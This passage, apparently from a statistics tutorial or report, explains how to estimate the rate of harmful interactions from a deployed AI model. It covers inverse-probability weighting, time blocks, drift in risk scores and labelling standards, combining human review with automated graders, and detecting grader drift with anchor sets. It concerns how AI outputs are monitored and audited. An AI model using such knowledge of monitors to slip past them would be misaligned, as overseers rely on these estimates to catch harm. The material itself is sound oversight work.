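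The risk score drifts when the operator retrains the classifier or when harmful requests take forms the classifier doesn't detect. The labelling standard drifts when the operator revises its definition of harm or when reviewers gradually become stricter or more lenient.

### What the estimate means under drift

If every interaction in the sampled period has a known, positive inclusion probability, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the period's average is unbiased, however much the model's behaviour, the requests or the risk score drift. Design-based inference treats outcomes as fixed, so Tuesday's interactions don't have to resemble Monday's, and the score doesn't have to predict harm equally well on both days.

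This result covers only the average over the period, not today's rate or next week's. A weekly rate of 140 per 100,000 could come from seven similar days or from a sharp rise on Friday.

Drift in the labelling standard is different because it changes the outcome being counted. Suppose a new guideline takes effect on Thursday and adds a category of harm. The model's rate is 77 per 100,000 under the old definition and 100 under the new one. If traffic is the same every day and the model doesn't change, the estimate for Monday to Sunday will average about 90. That figure combines three days under the old definition with four under the new one, so it is not the week's rate under either.

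If the operator has kept the sampled interactions, reviewers can relabel the first three days' sample under the new definition. They could also relabel only a random third of it and divide each π by three, but the estimate would be less precise. If the operator has deleted the interactions, the auditor should report the two parts of the week separately.

### Combining days with different volumes

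Pooling samples from different days without weights gives the wrong average when both the volume and the harm rate vary. Suppose a service has four quiet days, each with 1,000,000 interactions and a harm rate of 50 per 100,000, and three busy days, each with 2,000,000 interactions and a harm rate of 200 per 100,000. The quiet days contain 2,000 harmful interactions in total and the busy days contain 12,000, so the true weekly rate is 14,000 in 10,000,000, or 140 per 100,000.

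If the auditor draws a uniform sample of 1,000 interactions each day, reviewers will find on average 0.5 harmful interactions on a quiet day and 2 on a busy one. Over a week, that makes 8 in 7,000 reviews, or 114 per 100,000. This figure is too low because it weights busy and quiet days equally, although a busy day has twice the traffic.

Weighting each reviewed interaction by the inverse of its inclusion probability, π, corrects the error. An interaction has a π of 1/1,000 on a quiet day and 1/2,000 on a busy day, so the weighted count averages 4 × 0.5 × 1,000 + 3 × 2 × 2,000 = 14,000. Adding more reviews would not correct the unweighted figure; it would only make that figure vary less around 114.

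The daily samples don't have to be proportional to traffic. Tillé and Wilhelm (2016), in *Probability Sampling Designs*, call it misleading to say that a sample should be a "scale copy" of the population. But how the sample is divided among the days affects precision, as the table shows for 7,000 uniform reviews over the week.

| Reviews on each quiet / busy day | Standard error of weekly rate, per 100,000 | Standard error of a quiet day's rate | Standard error of a busy day's rate |
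|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 / 1,000 (equal) | 51 | 71 | 141 |
| 700 / 1,400 (proportional to traffic) | 45 | 84 | 119 |
| 438 / 1,750 (Neyman) | 43 | 107 | 107 |

Sampling each day in proportion to its volume is a good default. It achieves most of the possible gain in the weekly estimate's precision and requires only a forecast of volume, while Neyman allocation also requires a forecast of each day's harm rate. A team with fixed staffing can sample the same number of interactions each day and accept a somewhat larger error.

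### Time blocks

The auditor can spread the reviews over time by dividing the period into blocks, such as days or hours, and drawing a planned number of interactions from each. This is stratified sampling with the blocks as strata. Reservoir sampling works well within each block, because the block's volume becomes known when it ends.

Russo, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Aggregation Queries on Unstructured Streams of Data*, combine time blocks with score bands. Their system, InQuest, answers questions such as how many cars appear on average in a traffic camera's view. A cheap model scores every frame and an expensive one labels a sample. InQuest works as follows:

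1. It labels a uniform sample from the first block.
2. Before each later block, it updates the score bands so that they would have divided the preceding traffic about equally. It also updates the number of labels for each band. Both updates use a moving average that favours recent blocks.
3. It reserves a tenth of the labels to divide equally among the bands.
4. It draws the labels for each band with a separate reservoir.

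The reserved labels serve the same purpose as a floor on π. Without them, InQuest sometimes failed badly, because a band whose labels happened to show almost no variation could stay undersampled for the rest of the run.

Russo and colleagues tested InQuest on 100 artificial streams with one to five sudden shifts. Its error was 1.13 to 1.42 times lower on average than simpler streaming methods had, and about the same as a method that could examine all the scores in advance. On six real video and text streams, InQuest often had lower errors than that method. Russo and colleagues attribute this to the blocks, since records close together in time tend to be alike.

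These gains depend on the outcome being common. In tests restricted to certain records, such as frames with at least one car, between 37% and 89% of records qualified. Russo and colleagues recommend at least 20 to 100 labels per band and block. On the example day, 24 hourly blocks and three bands would make 72 cells, each with 14 reviews and 0.1 harmful interactions on average. An auditor can still spread reviews over the hours, but should use weeks of labels rather than the last hour's to decide how to divide them among the bands.

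Time blocks hardly improve the precision of a weekly harm rate. They remove only the part of the variance that comes from differences between blocks. In the example week, 40% of the traffic has a rate of 0.0005 and 60% a rate of 0.002, so the variance between days is

0.4 × 0.6 × (0.002 − 0.0005)² = 0.00000054.

The total variance of the outcome is 0.0014 × 0.9986 = 0.0014, so the differences between days account for about 0.04% of it. A simple random sample of 7,000 from the whole week has a standard error of 44.7 per 100,000. Dividing the sample among days in proportion to their traffic lowers the standard error by less than 0.01 per 100,000, even though the harm rate quadruples between quiet and busy days.

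More extreme drift makes little difference. If all 770 harmful interactions on the example day occurred within one hour, hourly blocks would lower the variance of a uniform sample's estimate by only 1.8%. About 98% of the interactions in that hour would still be harmless, so the variance would come mostly from which of that hour's interactions the sampler picked, rather than how many.

Time blocks are useful mainly because they guarantee a planned number of reviews in every period. They also give a rough estimate for each day. With 1,000 uniform reviews a day, the estimated harm rate has a standard error of 35 per 100,000 for the four quiet days combined and 82 for the three busy days combined. The true difference between the two rates is 150 per 100,000, but the estimate of that difference has a standard error of 89, so an auditor could easily miss a fourfold rise in harm after a full week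 of reviews.

### Spread designs and balanced sampling

*Spread designs* space the sample out without fixed blocks. In *Spatial Spread Sampling Using Weakly Associated Vectors*, Jauslin and Tillé (2019) use an earlier definition, by which a sample is well spread if every part of the space contains about as many selected units as expected. They work with maps, but the idea also applies to a timeline.

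Immediate decision sampling spreads a sample over a stream, and its windows control the spacing. Panahbehagh and colleagues give an example with seven units whose inclusion probabilities add up to three. With three small windows, the sample always contains one unit from each. When they treated the whole list as one window and drew 10,000 samples, about 0.6% of the samples consisted of the first three units.

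Spreading improves precision when neighbouring units have similar outcomes. Jauslin and Tillé use a model in which σₖ is the standard deviation of unit k's outcome around its predicted value and ρₖₗ is the correlation between the deviations of units k and l. The expected variance then includes the term

Σₖ Σₗ σₖσₗρₖₗ(πₖₗ − πₖπₗ)/(πₖπₗ).

A pair of different units lowers this sum if their outcomes are positively correlated and the sampler selects them together less often than independent sampling would. But if the correlation is close to zero, selecting them together less often lowers the sum by almost nothing. Soil measurements a few metres apart may be strongly correlated, whereas two interactions from the same day in the example week have a correlation of about 0.0004.

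The exception is a dense burst. Suppose all 770 harmful interactions fell within one window of 1,000 consecutive interactions. A uniform sample with windows of size one would take exactly one interaction from that window, and the standard error would fall from 88 to 42 per 100,000. But the auditor couldn't rely on this in advance, and the day's estimate would be either 100 per 100,000 or zero.

*Balanced sampling* uses other information the operator has about all the traffic. A sample is balanced if weighting it by 1/π reproduces known totals, such as the number of interactions in each language or the sum of all risk scores. *Sequential Spatially Balanced Sampling* describes a method for streams. Before deciding whether to select an interaction, the sampler waits for enough later ones to compensate for either choice. It then adjusts the later interactions' chances of selection so that the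 weighted totals still match. The wait can be very long when inclusion probabilities are small, as they are in an audit.

Balancing removes only the variance that the known quantities explain, which is again small for rare harm. On the example day, fixing the number of reviews in each score band, a simple form of balancing, lowers the variance of the near-optimal allocation by less than 1% compared with Poisson sampling.

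Robertson and colleagues match the whole distribution of the known variables, not just their totals. They prove an upper bound on the variance that tightens as the sample matches the population more closely. The bound assumes that units with identical known variables also have identical values of y/π. Rare harm violates this assumption. Two low-score interactions may have the same score and arrive in the same second, but if only one is harmful, their values of y/π under the near-optimal allocation are 1,520 and 0. The method also requires a complete list of the population, so an operator could use it only after the period ends, and only if it has kept the known variables for every interaction.

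### Short bursts

Spreading the sample over time guarantees that reviewers see something from every short period. Suppose a fault affects the model for five minutes on the example day, during which about 3,500 interactions arrive. A uniform sample of 1,000 would contain 3.5 of them on average. A simple random sample would miss all of them about 3% of the time, and would leave about nine of the day's 288 five-minute periods with no reviews.

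Sampling one interaction from each window of 1,000 would never miss the fault. Each window lasts about 86 seconds, so any five-minute period contains at least two complete windows.

But reviewing an interaction during the fault reveals harm only if that interaction is harmful. If half of the affected interactions were harmful, a simple random sample would catch at least one about 82% of the time, and windows of size one would catch at least one about 90% of the time. If 5% were harmful, both would do so about 16% of the time. Spreading the sample therefore helps most when a large share of the affected interactions are harmful.

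A risk score that detects the problem helps much more. If the classifier placed the affected interactions in the high-score band, where the near-optimal inclusion probability is 1/70, reviewers would see about 50 of them.

### The danger of a fixed rhythm

Regular spacing can bias the estimate if it matches a cycle in the traffic. Suppose traffic is steady and the harm rate is 188 per 100,000 for six hours each night and 40 for the rest of the day, so the average rate is 77. A team that reviews only interactions from the hour after 11 a.m. will estimate about 40, however many months it continues. Interactions outside that hour have a π of zero, so weighting cannot correct for their absence.

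Choosing one hour at random and sampling from it every day for a month gives an unbiased estimate. The average over all possible choices is 77, but any particular month's estimate will be close to either 40 or 188. Choosing a new random hour every day is better, and sampling from every hour is better still.

*Framework for IP Performance Metrics* (Paxson, 1998) warns of the same problem in measuring Internet traffic and favours random gaps drawn from an exponential distribution, which make the time of the next measurement unpredictable. Poisson sampling with equal inclusion probabilities has the same advantage.

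Regular sampling also has advantages. *Network performance measurement with periodic streams* (Raisanen, 2002) notes that it simplifies some analyses and encourages dense sampling, which can capture very short events. But the paper is about automatic measurements at rates such as 10 to 100 per second, and an audit with one review every 86 seconds can't sample that densely.

Jauslin and Tillé cite earlier proofs that systematic sampling is the best design for autocorrelated data, where neighbouring values resemble one another. But it can produce an unrepresentative sample if the data has a cycle that matches the sampling interval. Sampling from windows of size one is a good compromise because it spreads the sample almost as evenly but selects at random within each window.

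### Sliding windows and recency-weighted samples

A *sliding window* gives an estimate for the most recent stretch of traffic, such as the last seven days. Each day the auditor adds the newest sample and drops the oldest. A longer window is more precise but responds more slowly to change. If every day repeats the example day's traffic and the auditor uses the near-optimal allocation, the standard error is 48 per 100,000 for a one-day window, 18 for seven days and 9 for 28 days. The interactions in a 28-day window are 13.5 days old on average, counting today's as zero.

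A *recency-weighted* sample makes interactions gradually less likely to be included as they age. *Temporally-Biased Sampling Schemes for Online Model Management* (Hentschel, Haas and Tian, 2019) introduces a reservoir method for this called R-TBS. Each interaction has a weight of 1 when it arrives, and in the simplest version the weight shrinks by a constant factor per unit of time. R-TBS keeps inclusion probabilities proportional to these weights and never exceeds the reservoir's capacity.

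Suppose 1,000,000 interactions arrive each day, the reservoir holds 1,000, and each interaction's weight falls by a quarter every day. The total weight settles at 1,000,000 + 750,000 + 562,500 + … = 4,000,000. An interaction from today has a π of 1/4,000, one from yesterday 1/5,333, and one from a week ago about 1/30,000. The reservoir contains 250 of today's interactions.

If 2,000,000 interactions arrive the next day, the total weight becomes 0.75 × 4,000,000 + 2,000,000 = 5,000,000. R-TBS then keeps 600 older interactions and adds 400 new ones. T-TBS, a simpler method by the same researchers, keeps each old interaction with probability 0.75 and admits each new one with a fixed probability of 1/4,000. It would keep about 750 old interactions and admit about 500 new ones, exceeding the target by about 250. *Temporally-Biased Sampling for Online Model Management* (Hentschel, Haas and Tian,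 2018) shows that T-TBS can lose control of the sample size when arrival rates change unpredictably.

The raw share of harmful interactions in a full R-TBS reservoir estimates a recency-weighted average,

Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where wᵢ is interaction i's current weight and the sums run over all traffic so far. This is one case in which the unweighted share has a clear meaning, because the sampler has already applied the weights. It is not the rate for today, this week or any other definite period. To estimate the plain total, the auditor would have to divide by π, and a single old harmful interaction could then dominate the result.

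An audit that keeps its daily labels doesn't need a special sampler to obtain this average. It can weight the daily estimates instead. If Ŷₖ is the estimated number of harmful interactions k days ago, Nₖ is the traffic on that day and d is the daily factor, the recency-weighted rate is

Σ dᵏŶₖ / Σ dᵏNₖ.

This uses all 1,000 reviews from each day, whereas the R-TBS reservoir above takes in only 250 a day. With d = 0.75 and equal daily traffic, the standard error is 18 per 100,000, the same as for a seven-day window. The weighted average age of the interactions is also the same, at three days.

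If the true rate suddenly doubled from 77 to 154 per 100,000, the two methods would give different estimates on average, as the table shows.

| Full days since the change | Latest day only | Seven-day window | Recency-weighted, d = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 154 | 88 | 96 |
| 3 | 154 | 110 | 122 |
| 7 | 154 | 154 | 144 |
| Standard error before the change | 48 | 18 | 18 |

A recency-weighted estimate responds faster at first, but the old rate still influences it after a week. An estimate from the latest day alone responds immediately, but its standard error is so large that a doubling on one day could easily be chance.

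The seven-day window also has an advantage for a published rate if traffic follows a weekly cycle. Suppose the pattern of four quiet days followed by three busy ones repeats every week. The true rate over any seven-day window is then 140 per 100,000, but the recency-weighted average with d = 0.75 would swing from 102 at the end of the quiet days to 170 at the end of the busy ones, even though nothing changes from one week to the next. Windows of 14 or 28 days also avoid this swing.

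R-TBS is more useful for its original purpose of keeping machine-learning models up to date. Hentschel and colleagues object to sliding windows because a model trained on a sliding window loses patterns that may return, for example after a holiday. They cite a study of Twitter in which a sliding window missed almost a quarter of the top influencers because those users had temporarily stopped posting. An operator could use R-TBS to retrain its risk classifier on a sample that is mostly recent but still contains some older forms of harm.

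The best rate of decay depends on how long old patterns remain useful. Hentschel and colleagues give the example of a decay factor of about 0.944 per batch, which makes an item from 40 batches ago a tenth as likely to be in the sample as a new one. If labels are available, the operator can also try several factors and keep the one that gives the most accurate classifier.

### When the risk score gets worse

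Drift in the risk score leaves the estimate unbiased but can make it much less precise. Suppose the classifier doesn't recognise a new kind of harmful request, which adds 300 harmful interactions to the example day's low-score band. That band now contains 390 harmful interactions instead of 90, and the day's true rate rises from 77 to 107 per 100,000.

Under the near-optimal allocation, each low-score interaction has an inclusion probability of 1/1,520. The new cases therefore add 300 × 1,519, or about 456,000, to a variance of 232,000, which raises the standard error from 48 to 83 per 100,000. The estimate still averages 107 because reviewers occasionally find one of the new cases, and each one they find counts as 1,520 cases.

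The reviewers would hardly notice the change from the number of cases they find, because the average rises only from 7.7 to 7.9 a day. In the low-score band, they would find a harmful case about once every four days instead of once every 17, or about eight in 30 days instead of two.

The standard error rises much more under an allocation that neglects the low-score band. Under the concentrated allocation, which gives that band only 100 reviews, it would rise from 93 to 189, compared with 103 for a uniform sample. The near-optimal allocation remains better than a uniform sample even after the score has missed most of a large new category of harm.

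Refitting the allocation to the new harm rates would lower the standard error only from 83 to 79. The main problem is that the score now separates harmful from harmless interactions less well, so the operator has to improve the classifier. Reviewed examples of the new harm would help, but random sampling finds only about one every five days. The operator may need to search for more, and it should keep those searches separate from the sample used to estimate the rate.

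A classifier can also start giving too many high scores. If an update moved 40,000 interactions from the low-score band to the high-score band, the planned probabilities would select about 550 more interactions than reviewers could read. Pacing would keep the total within the budget by lowering π for later traffic. The operator can reduce the problem by setting the band limits from the ranking of recent scores, as Russo and colleagues do, instead of fixing them in advance. Before relying on a new classifier, the operator should run it on recent traffic, because limits based on yesterday's scores would otherwise come from the old classifier.

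## Combining human review with an automated grader

So far, the risk score has only determined which interactions people review. An operator can also run an *automated grader*, a model that labels interactions as harmful or not, and use its labels in the estimate. The grader makes mistakes, so the auditor can't rely on just counting the interactions it labels harmful, but can use the sampled human reviews to correct that count without bias.

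### The difference estimator

Let fᵢ be the grader's prediction for interaction i, either a label of 0 or 1 or a probability in between. The *difference estimator* adds up the predictions for the whole stream and then corrects the total with the weighted errors in the sample:

Ŷ = Σ fᵢ (over all N interactions) + Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ)/πᵢ (over the sampled interactions).

The second sum averages Σ(yᵢ − fᵢ), which is Y − Σfᵢ, by the same argument as for the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Adding the first sum, Σfᵢ, gives an estimate that averages Y, however bad the grader is. If a grader labelled everything harmful on the example day, the first sum would be 1,000,000 and the corrections would average −999,230, so the estimate would still average the true total of 770.

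The grader's predictions must not depend on which interactions the sampler picked. If the operator trained the grader on today's reviews and then used it to regrade today's traffic, it would make fewer errors on the reviewed interactions than on the rest, and the correction would be too small. Training on earlier days' reviews avoids this.

Skalnes and Oberst point out that the error of this estimator is the Horvitz–Thompson error with the residual yᵢ − fᵢ in place of yᵢ. The earlier results therefore carry over. Under Poisson sampling,

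Var(Ŷ) = Σ (1/πᵢ − 1)(yᵢ − fᵢ)², summed over all N interactions.

If the grader gives labels of 0 or 1, a correct label adds nothing to the variance. A missed harmful interaction or a flagged harmless one adds as much as a harmful interaction with the same inclusion probability would add without a grader.

### What a grader saves on the example day

Suppose a grader labels the example day's traffic as in the table. The variances are for the near-optimal allocation of 1,000 reviews.

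| Band | Harmful | Harmful and flagged | Harmless but flagged | Grader errors | Variance without grader, in thousands | Variance with grader, in thousands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 500 | 450 | 100 | 150 | 34 | 10 |
| Middle score | 180 | 120 | 30 | 90 | 61 | 30 |
| Low score | 90 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 137 | 137 |
| Whole day | 770 | 570 | 130 | 330 | 232 | 178 |

The grader flags 700 interactions, and the corrections average +70. The grader catches 90% of the harm in the high-score band and two-thirds in the middle band, with very few false flags. Yet the standard error falls only from 48 to 42 per 100,000, about the same reduction as 300 extra reviews would give. The grader labels all 90 harmful interactions in the low-score band as harmless, so their residuals are 1 and they still contribute 137,000 to the variance. Even a perfect grader for the upper two bands would leave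 a standard error of 37 per 100,000.

A grader that caught half of the harm in the low-score band would lower the variance by 68,000, about twice what the whole high-score band contributes, but only if it raised extremely few false flags. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless low-score interactions and still caught no harm there, it would add 90 errors and double that band's variance. The standard error would rise to 56, higher than with no grader. *Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* notes that the variance approaches the Horvitz–Thompson variance when predictions are poor, but when harm is rare, the variance can go well above that. The estimate could even be negative, because each of those false flags found in review would subtract 1,520 from the count.

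Within a band, flags lower the variance only if more than half of them are correct. The auditor can relax this requirement by replacing each flag with the probability that it is correct, such as 0.1 if one flag in ten is right. Such predictions never raise the expected variance, but a well-calibrated prediction of p lowers an interaction's expected contribution by only the fraction p, from p to p(1 − p), with both multiplied by the same factor. Using the band averages of 5%, 0.2% and 0.01% as predictions would lower the example day's variance by less than 1%.

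Graders may also miss harm for reasons that have little to do with the underlying model's capability. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch of 100 simulated conversations, its automated quality gate failed none, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. In a larger set of 220, the model that scored the conversations wrote notes describing 114 problems with order confirmation or the shopping cart. It filed 113 of them under "brand voice" because its rubric had no suitable category, and the gate didn't use the scores. The study covers a single product, but it is a good reason to check whether the problems a model describes affect the final label before blaming the model for missing them.

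### Prediction-powered and active inference

Machine-learning researchers know the difference estimator as *prediction-powered inference* (PPI). Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that the two formulas for a mean are identical under uniform sampling, and traces the survey version to work by Cassel and colleagues in 1976. A later refinement, PPI++, multiplies the predictions by a factor λ chosen to reduce the variance. λ is close to 1 when the predictions are accurate and close to 0 when they are useless. PPI++ matches another survey method, the generalised regression estimator.

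The two traditions differ in what they estimate. Prediction-powered inference is usually model-based, so its variance includes a term for the limited number of interactions the automated grader has scored. That term disappears in a design-based audit if the grader scores all of the day's traffic, because the sum of its predictions is then known.

Mozer also warns against using one pooled correction to compare groups. Suppose the true harm rate is 77 per 100,000 in both English and Spanish, but the grader's estimate is 10 too low in English and 50 too low in Spanish. A pooled correction raises both estimates by the same amount and leaves a false difference of 40. Reviewing more interactions doesn't remove this difference, so the auditor has to calculate a separate correction for each language.

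*Active Statistical Inference*, by Zrnic and Candès, extends the method to unequal inclusion probabilities. The best rule makes π proportional to the square root of the expected squared error, E[(y − f)²], given what is known before review. This is the earlier square-root rule applied to the grader's errors instead of harm. For the grader in the table, this rule would move about 100 reviews from the upper two bands to the low-score band and lower the standard error from 42 to 41.

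The practical rule that Zrnic and Candès use for yes/no outcomes is less suitable for rare harm. It makes π proportional to 2 × min(p, 1 − p), where p is the model's probability of a "yes". When every p is below one half, the rounded prediction is always "harmless" and the rule becomes the proportional allocation, which is no better than a uniform sample. Their default for streams mixes the rule equally with a uniform one, which fixes this problem much as mixing fixed the concentrated allocation.

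### Paying for the grader

Running a grader on every interaction costs money that could pay for more reviews. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out how to divide a budget between the two. Each graded interaction costs c_g and each review costs c_h, so grading T interactions and reviewing a share r of them costs T(c_g + r × c_h). Let V be the variance of the outcome and M the mean squared difference between the grader and the reviewers. If reviewers see a uniform sample of the graded interactions, the best share is

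r = √[(c_g/c_h) × M/(V − M)].

The grader is worth its cost only if M is less than V × c_h/(c_h + c_g). Otherwise, the whole budget should go to human reviews. When harm is rare, V is small, so the grader must make very few errors. On the example day V is 0.00077, which rules out a grader whose raw labels are wrong more than about 770 times in a million. A false-positive rate of 0.1% would alone produce about 1,000 errors per million.

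The grader in the table makes 330 errors per million and passes. If a review costs $3, grading costs 0.3 cents, and the operator has $6,000, the best share is about 2.7%. The table compares this with other ways to spend the money.

| Use of $6,000 | Reviews | Standard error per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform reviews, no grader | 2,000 | 62 |
| Grade everything, uniform reviews | 1,000 | 57 |
| Grade a random 70,000, uniform reviews of those | 1,930 | 42 |
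| No grader, near-optimal reviews by score band | 2,000 | 34 |
| Grade the upper two bands only, near-optimal reviews | 1,900 | 30 |

Using the cost formula is much better than grading everything, but using the risk score to choose reviews saves more than the grader does. The last option is the best because it avoids the expense of grading the low-score band, where this grader finds nothing. The difference estimator permits this because the auditor can set f to zero for every ungraded interaction.

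Angelopoulos and colleagues also derive the best policy when the chance of review may depend on the interaction. It follows the same square-root rule, except that interactions above a certain level of uncertainty are always reviewed. They tested the policy by estimating how often GPT-4 beats Claude 2.1 in the Chatbot Arena comparisons. The expensive rater was the majority of ten judgements by Gemini 1.5 Flash, rather than a person, and the cheap rater was a small model trained to predict those judgements. To reach a typical error of five percentage points, the policy needed about 40% of the budget that expensive ratings alone would have required. On a question-answering dataset with human labels, varying the chance of review was little better than reviewing a well-chosen fixed share of interactions.

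Those outcomes are common, so the policy is much easier to set. When no related dataset was available, the researchers labelled the first 200 examples to estimate the grader's errors. But on the example day, 200 uniformly sampled interactions would contain only 0.15 harmful ones on average. Their theory also assumes an unlimited supply of interactions from one distribution, while an audit covers a fixed set of interactions from one day.

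### Is a constant rate just as good?

Unequal sampling by score band nearly halves the standard error on the example day. This appears to conflict with a proof by Sfyraki and Wang, reported in *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), that uncertainty-driven sampling is asymptotically no better than a fixed rate for prediction-powered means. If that were true in general, the score bands would bring no such gain.

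The theorem in Sfyraki and Wang (2026), *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, covers only rules that set the chance of review from past interactions, without looking at the current one. Such a rule can't give a suspicious interaction a higher chance of review than an ordinary one. Raising the chance of review always lowers the variance, so the best such rule keeps that chance as high as the budget allows. The theorem doesn't apply to sampling by risk score, because a risk score is information about the current interaction.

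In the paper's experiments on a survey taken after the 2020 US election, sampling at a uniform rate gave slightly narrower intervals than an equal mixture of uniform and uncertainty-driven sampling. Results were similar for politeness ratings, wine reviews and artificial data. This fits the earlier finding that unequal allocation gains little when the outcome's standard deviation is about the same everywhere. None of the three real datasets has a rare outcome.

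The theorem assumes that the interactions are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that no single term in the estimate exceeds a limit G, and that the chance of review never falls below a chosen floor. Bursts and drift violate these assumptions. Rare harm is compatible with them, but the guarantee is too weak to be useful when harm is rare. Reviewing one interaction in 1,000 makes G about 1,000. On the example day, the paper's error bound then guarantees only that, with 95% probability, the estimate is within about 1,120 per 100,000 of the true rate, which is 77 per 100,000.

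### Errors and disagreement among reviewers

The difference estimator uses the reviewers' verdicts to correct the grader, so any errors in those verdicts remain in the estimate. If reviewers wrongly marked one in 1,000 harmless interactions as harmful, the estimated rate would still more than double, however large the sample.

Having someone else check the verdicts can remove much of this error. Under the near-optimal allocation, the reviewers would return about nine harmful verdicts a day, one of them false. A more experienced reviewer could recheck all nine in under half an hour. Missed harm takes more work to find. If reviewers overlook a tenth of the harmful interactions, fewer than one a day is hidden among about 990 harmless verdicts. The auditor can recheck a random share of these verdicts and weight any missed harm found. This is the difference estimator with the reviewers in place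 of the grader.

Reviewers sometimes disagree even when nobody has made a mistake. *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) cites a study that collected 100 labels for each of a selected set of sentence pairs, where the task was to judge how one sentence bears on the truth of the other. The new majority label differed from the original one for 25% of the pairs from one dataset and 32% from another. The paper also cites expert ratings of text summaries with an agreement score of 0.413, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

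The audit therefore has to define harm in terms of a group of reviewers, and the choice of definition can matter more than the sampling error. Suppose 10,000 of the day's interactions are borderline, and a tenth of all reviewers would call each one harmful. These interactions add nothing to the rate if harm means a majority verdict, but if each counts as the share of reviewers who would call it harmful, they add 1,000 to the count, or 100 per 100,000. Assigning one random reviewer to each interaction gives an unbiased estimate under the second definition but not the first.

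Mehrotra and colleagues avoided a single standard by making separate estimates for each age group. Their results also show how badly an uncorrected grader can represent people. They aimed for intervals that would contain the true group average at least 90% of the time. For offensiveness, intervals based only on GPT-5.2's ratings, with no examples in the prompt, contained it 11.7% of the time, compared with 95% for intervals that used human labels to correct the model's ratings.

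### The Rogan–Gladen correction

An auditor who knows how often a grader errs can correct its raw rate without reviewing today's traffic. The *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, published in 1978 for medical screening tests, uses two error rates. *Sensitivity*, written Se, is the share of harmful interactions that the grader flags, and *specificity*, written Sp, is the share of harmless ones that it leaves unflagged. If the true harm rate is θ, the share of interactions flagged is

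a = Se × θ + (1 − Sp)(1 − θ).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for θ:

θ = (a + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1).

On the example day, a grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9% would flag 69 harmful and 100 harmless interactions per 100,000. The raw rate would be 169 per 100,000, more than twice the true rate, even though the grader classifies about 99.9% of interactions correctly. The correction subtracts 100 and divides by 0.899, which gives 77 per 100,000.

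It is difficult to know the specificity accurately enough. If it were really 99.95% and the auditor used 99.9%, the flagged rate would be 119 and the corrected rate 21. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a variance formula that includes the uncertainty in both error rates. With human labels for 1,000 harmless interactions, the uncertainty in specificity alone gives the corrected harm rate a standard error of 111 per 100,000, which is larger than the 88 from a uniform sample of 1,000 with no grader. With 10,000 harmless interactions, the standard error is still 35. Sensitivity matters much less, and 20 labelled harmful interactions would keep its contribution to about 6.

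The correction can fail when the grader flags very little. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies it to a classifier that looks for similar pairs of items in peer reviews. The classifier correctly rejected 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs, for an estimated specificity of 96.8%. Any flagged rate below 3.2% therefore gives a corrected rate below zero, which the paper replaces with zero. In a harm audit, a grader with the same specificity would reach that threshold at 3,200 flags per 100,000 interactions. Zhang and colleagues point out that the correction cannot help when a gate raises no flags, as in their study. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the result becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than one, because the correction's denominator is then close to zero.

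The method has an advantage when the labelled data come from elsewhere. Lee and colleagues show that it stays unbiased when harm is more common in the labelled set than in the traffic, provided the grader's error rates are the same in both. An auditor could then use a labelled set that is half harmful. But error rates often depend on the kind of harm. The grader in the first table catches 90% of harm in the high-score band and 74% overall. An auditor who measured sensitivity on high-score cases would estimate a harm rate of 63 per 100,000 instead of 77, even after correcting perfectly for false flags. If people are already reviewing a random sample of current traffic, the difference estimator is the better choice because it doesn't assume constant error rates.

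### When the grader changes

A grader can change when its provider updates the model or someone edits its prompt. The difference estimator remains unbiased if both of its sums use the prediction originally recorded for each interaction. It becomes biased if the operator regrades only the reviewed interactions. Suppose the old grader flagged 700 interactions on the example day and a new, perfect grader regrades the sample. The corrections would all be zero, and the estimate would be 700 instead of 770.

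A change in the grader is a bigger problem for a team that tracks the grader's scores from hour to hour, because a jump in the scores could come from the grader or from the audited model. Li's *Who Drifted* separates the two causes with an *anchor set*, a fixed collection of items that people labelled before monitoring began. The current grader rescores a randomly chosen anchor at regular intervals. The anchors never change, so any lasting shift in the gap between the grader's scores and the human labels must come from the grader.

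The method runs one alarm on the traffic and another on the anchors, using the anytime-valid tests explained in the next section. It attributes the problem to the grader if the anchor alarm sounds before the traffic alarm or within a set number of items after it, called the *guard window*. Otherwise, it attributes the problem to the audited system. If both have changed, it attributes the problem to the grader, because a changed grader makes the traffic alarm unreliable.

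Li tested this on simulated streams of 1,200 items, built from human-rated assistant responses (HelpSteer2) and summaries (TL;DR). The grader changed after item 300. In the main setup, there were 200 anchors and the grader rescored one after every five items. Li tried two real changes:

- **A new version.** Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash made most scores slightly more lenient, by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The anchors detected this in all 60 runs on the responses and in 50 of 60 on the summaries, typically about 500 items after the change. With 50 anchors and one rescoring every 20 items, they detected it in only 4 of 60 runs on each. The method never blamed the system, but this was partly guaranteed, because the traffic alarm responds only to falling scores.
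- **A stricter prompt.** Telling the same model to grade more harshly lowered most scores, by up to 0.15 on the responses and 0.23 on the summaries. This could set off the traffic alarm and was therefore a harder test. With a guard window of 50 items, the method wrongly blamed the system in 29 of 120 runs on the responses and 5 of 120 on the summaries. A window of 300 reduced these to 10 and 0, but the team then has to wait longer before it can blame the system.

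These experiments track average quality scores, where a change in the grader shifts many scores a little. An anchor set for rare harm needs a different mix, since 200 randomly drawn interactions would usually include no harmful ones. The auditor could use 100 harmful and 100 harmless anchors, which would reveal a large fall in sensitivity but not a small rise in false flags. If the false-positive rate rose from 0.01% to 0.1%, the grader would flag 90 more interactions per 100,000, but on average only 0.09 more of the 100 harmless anchors. To catch this, the operator can run the old and new graders on the same day's traffic and have people review a sample of the interactions where the two graders disagree.

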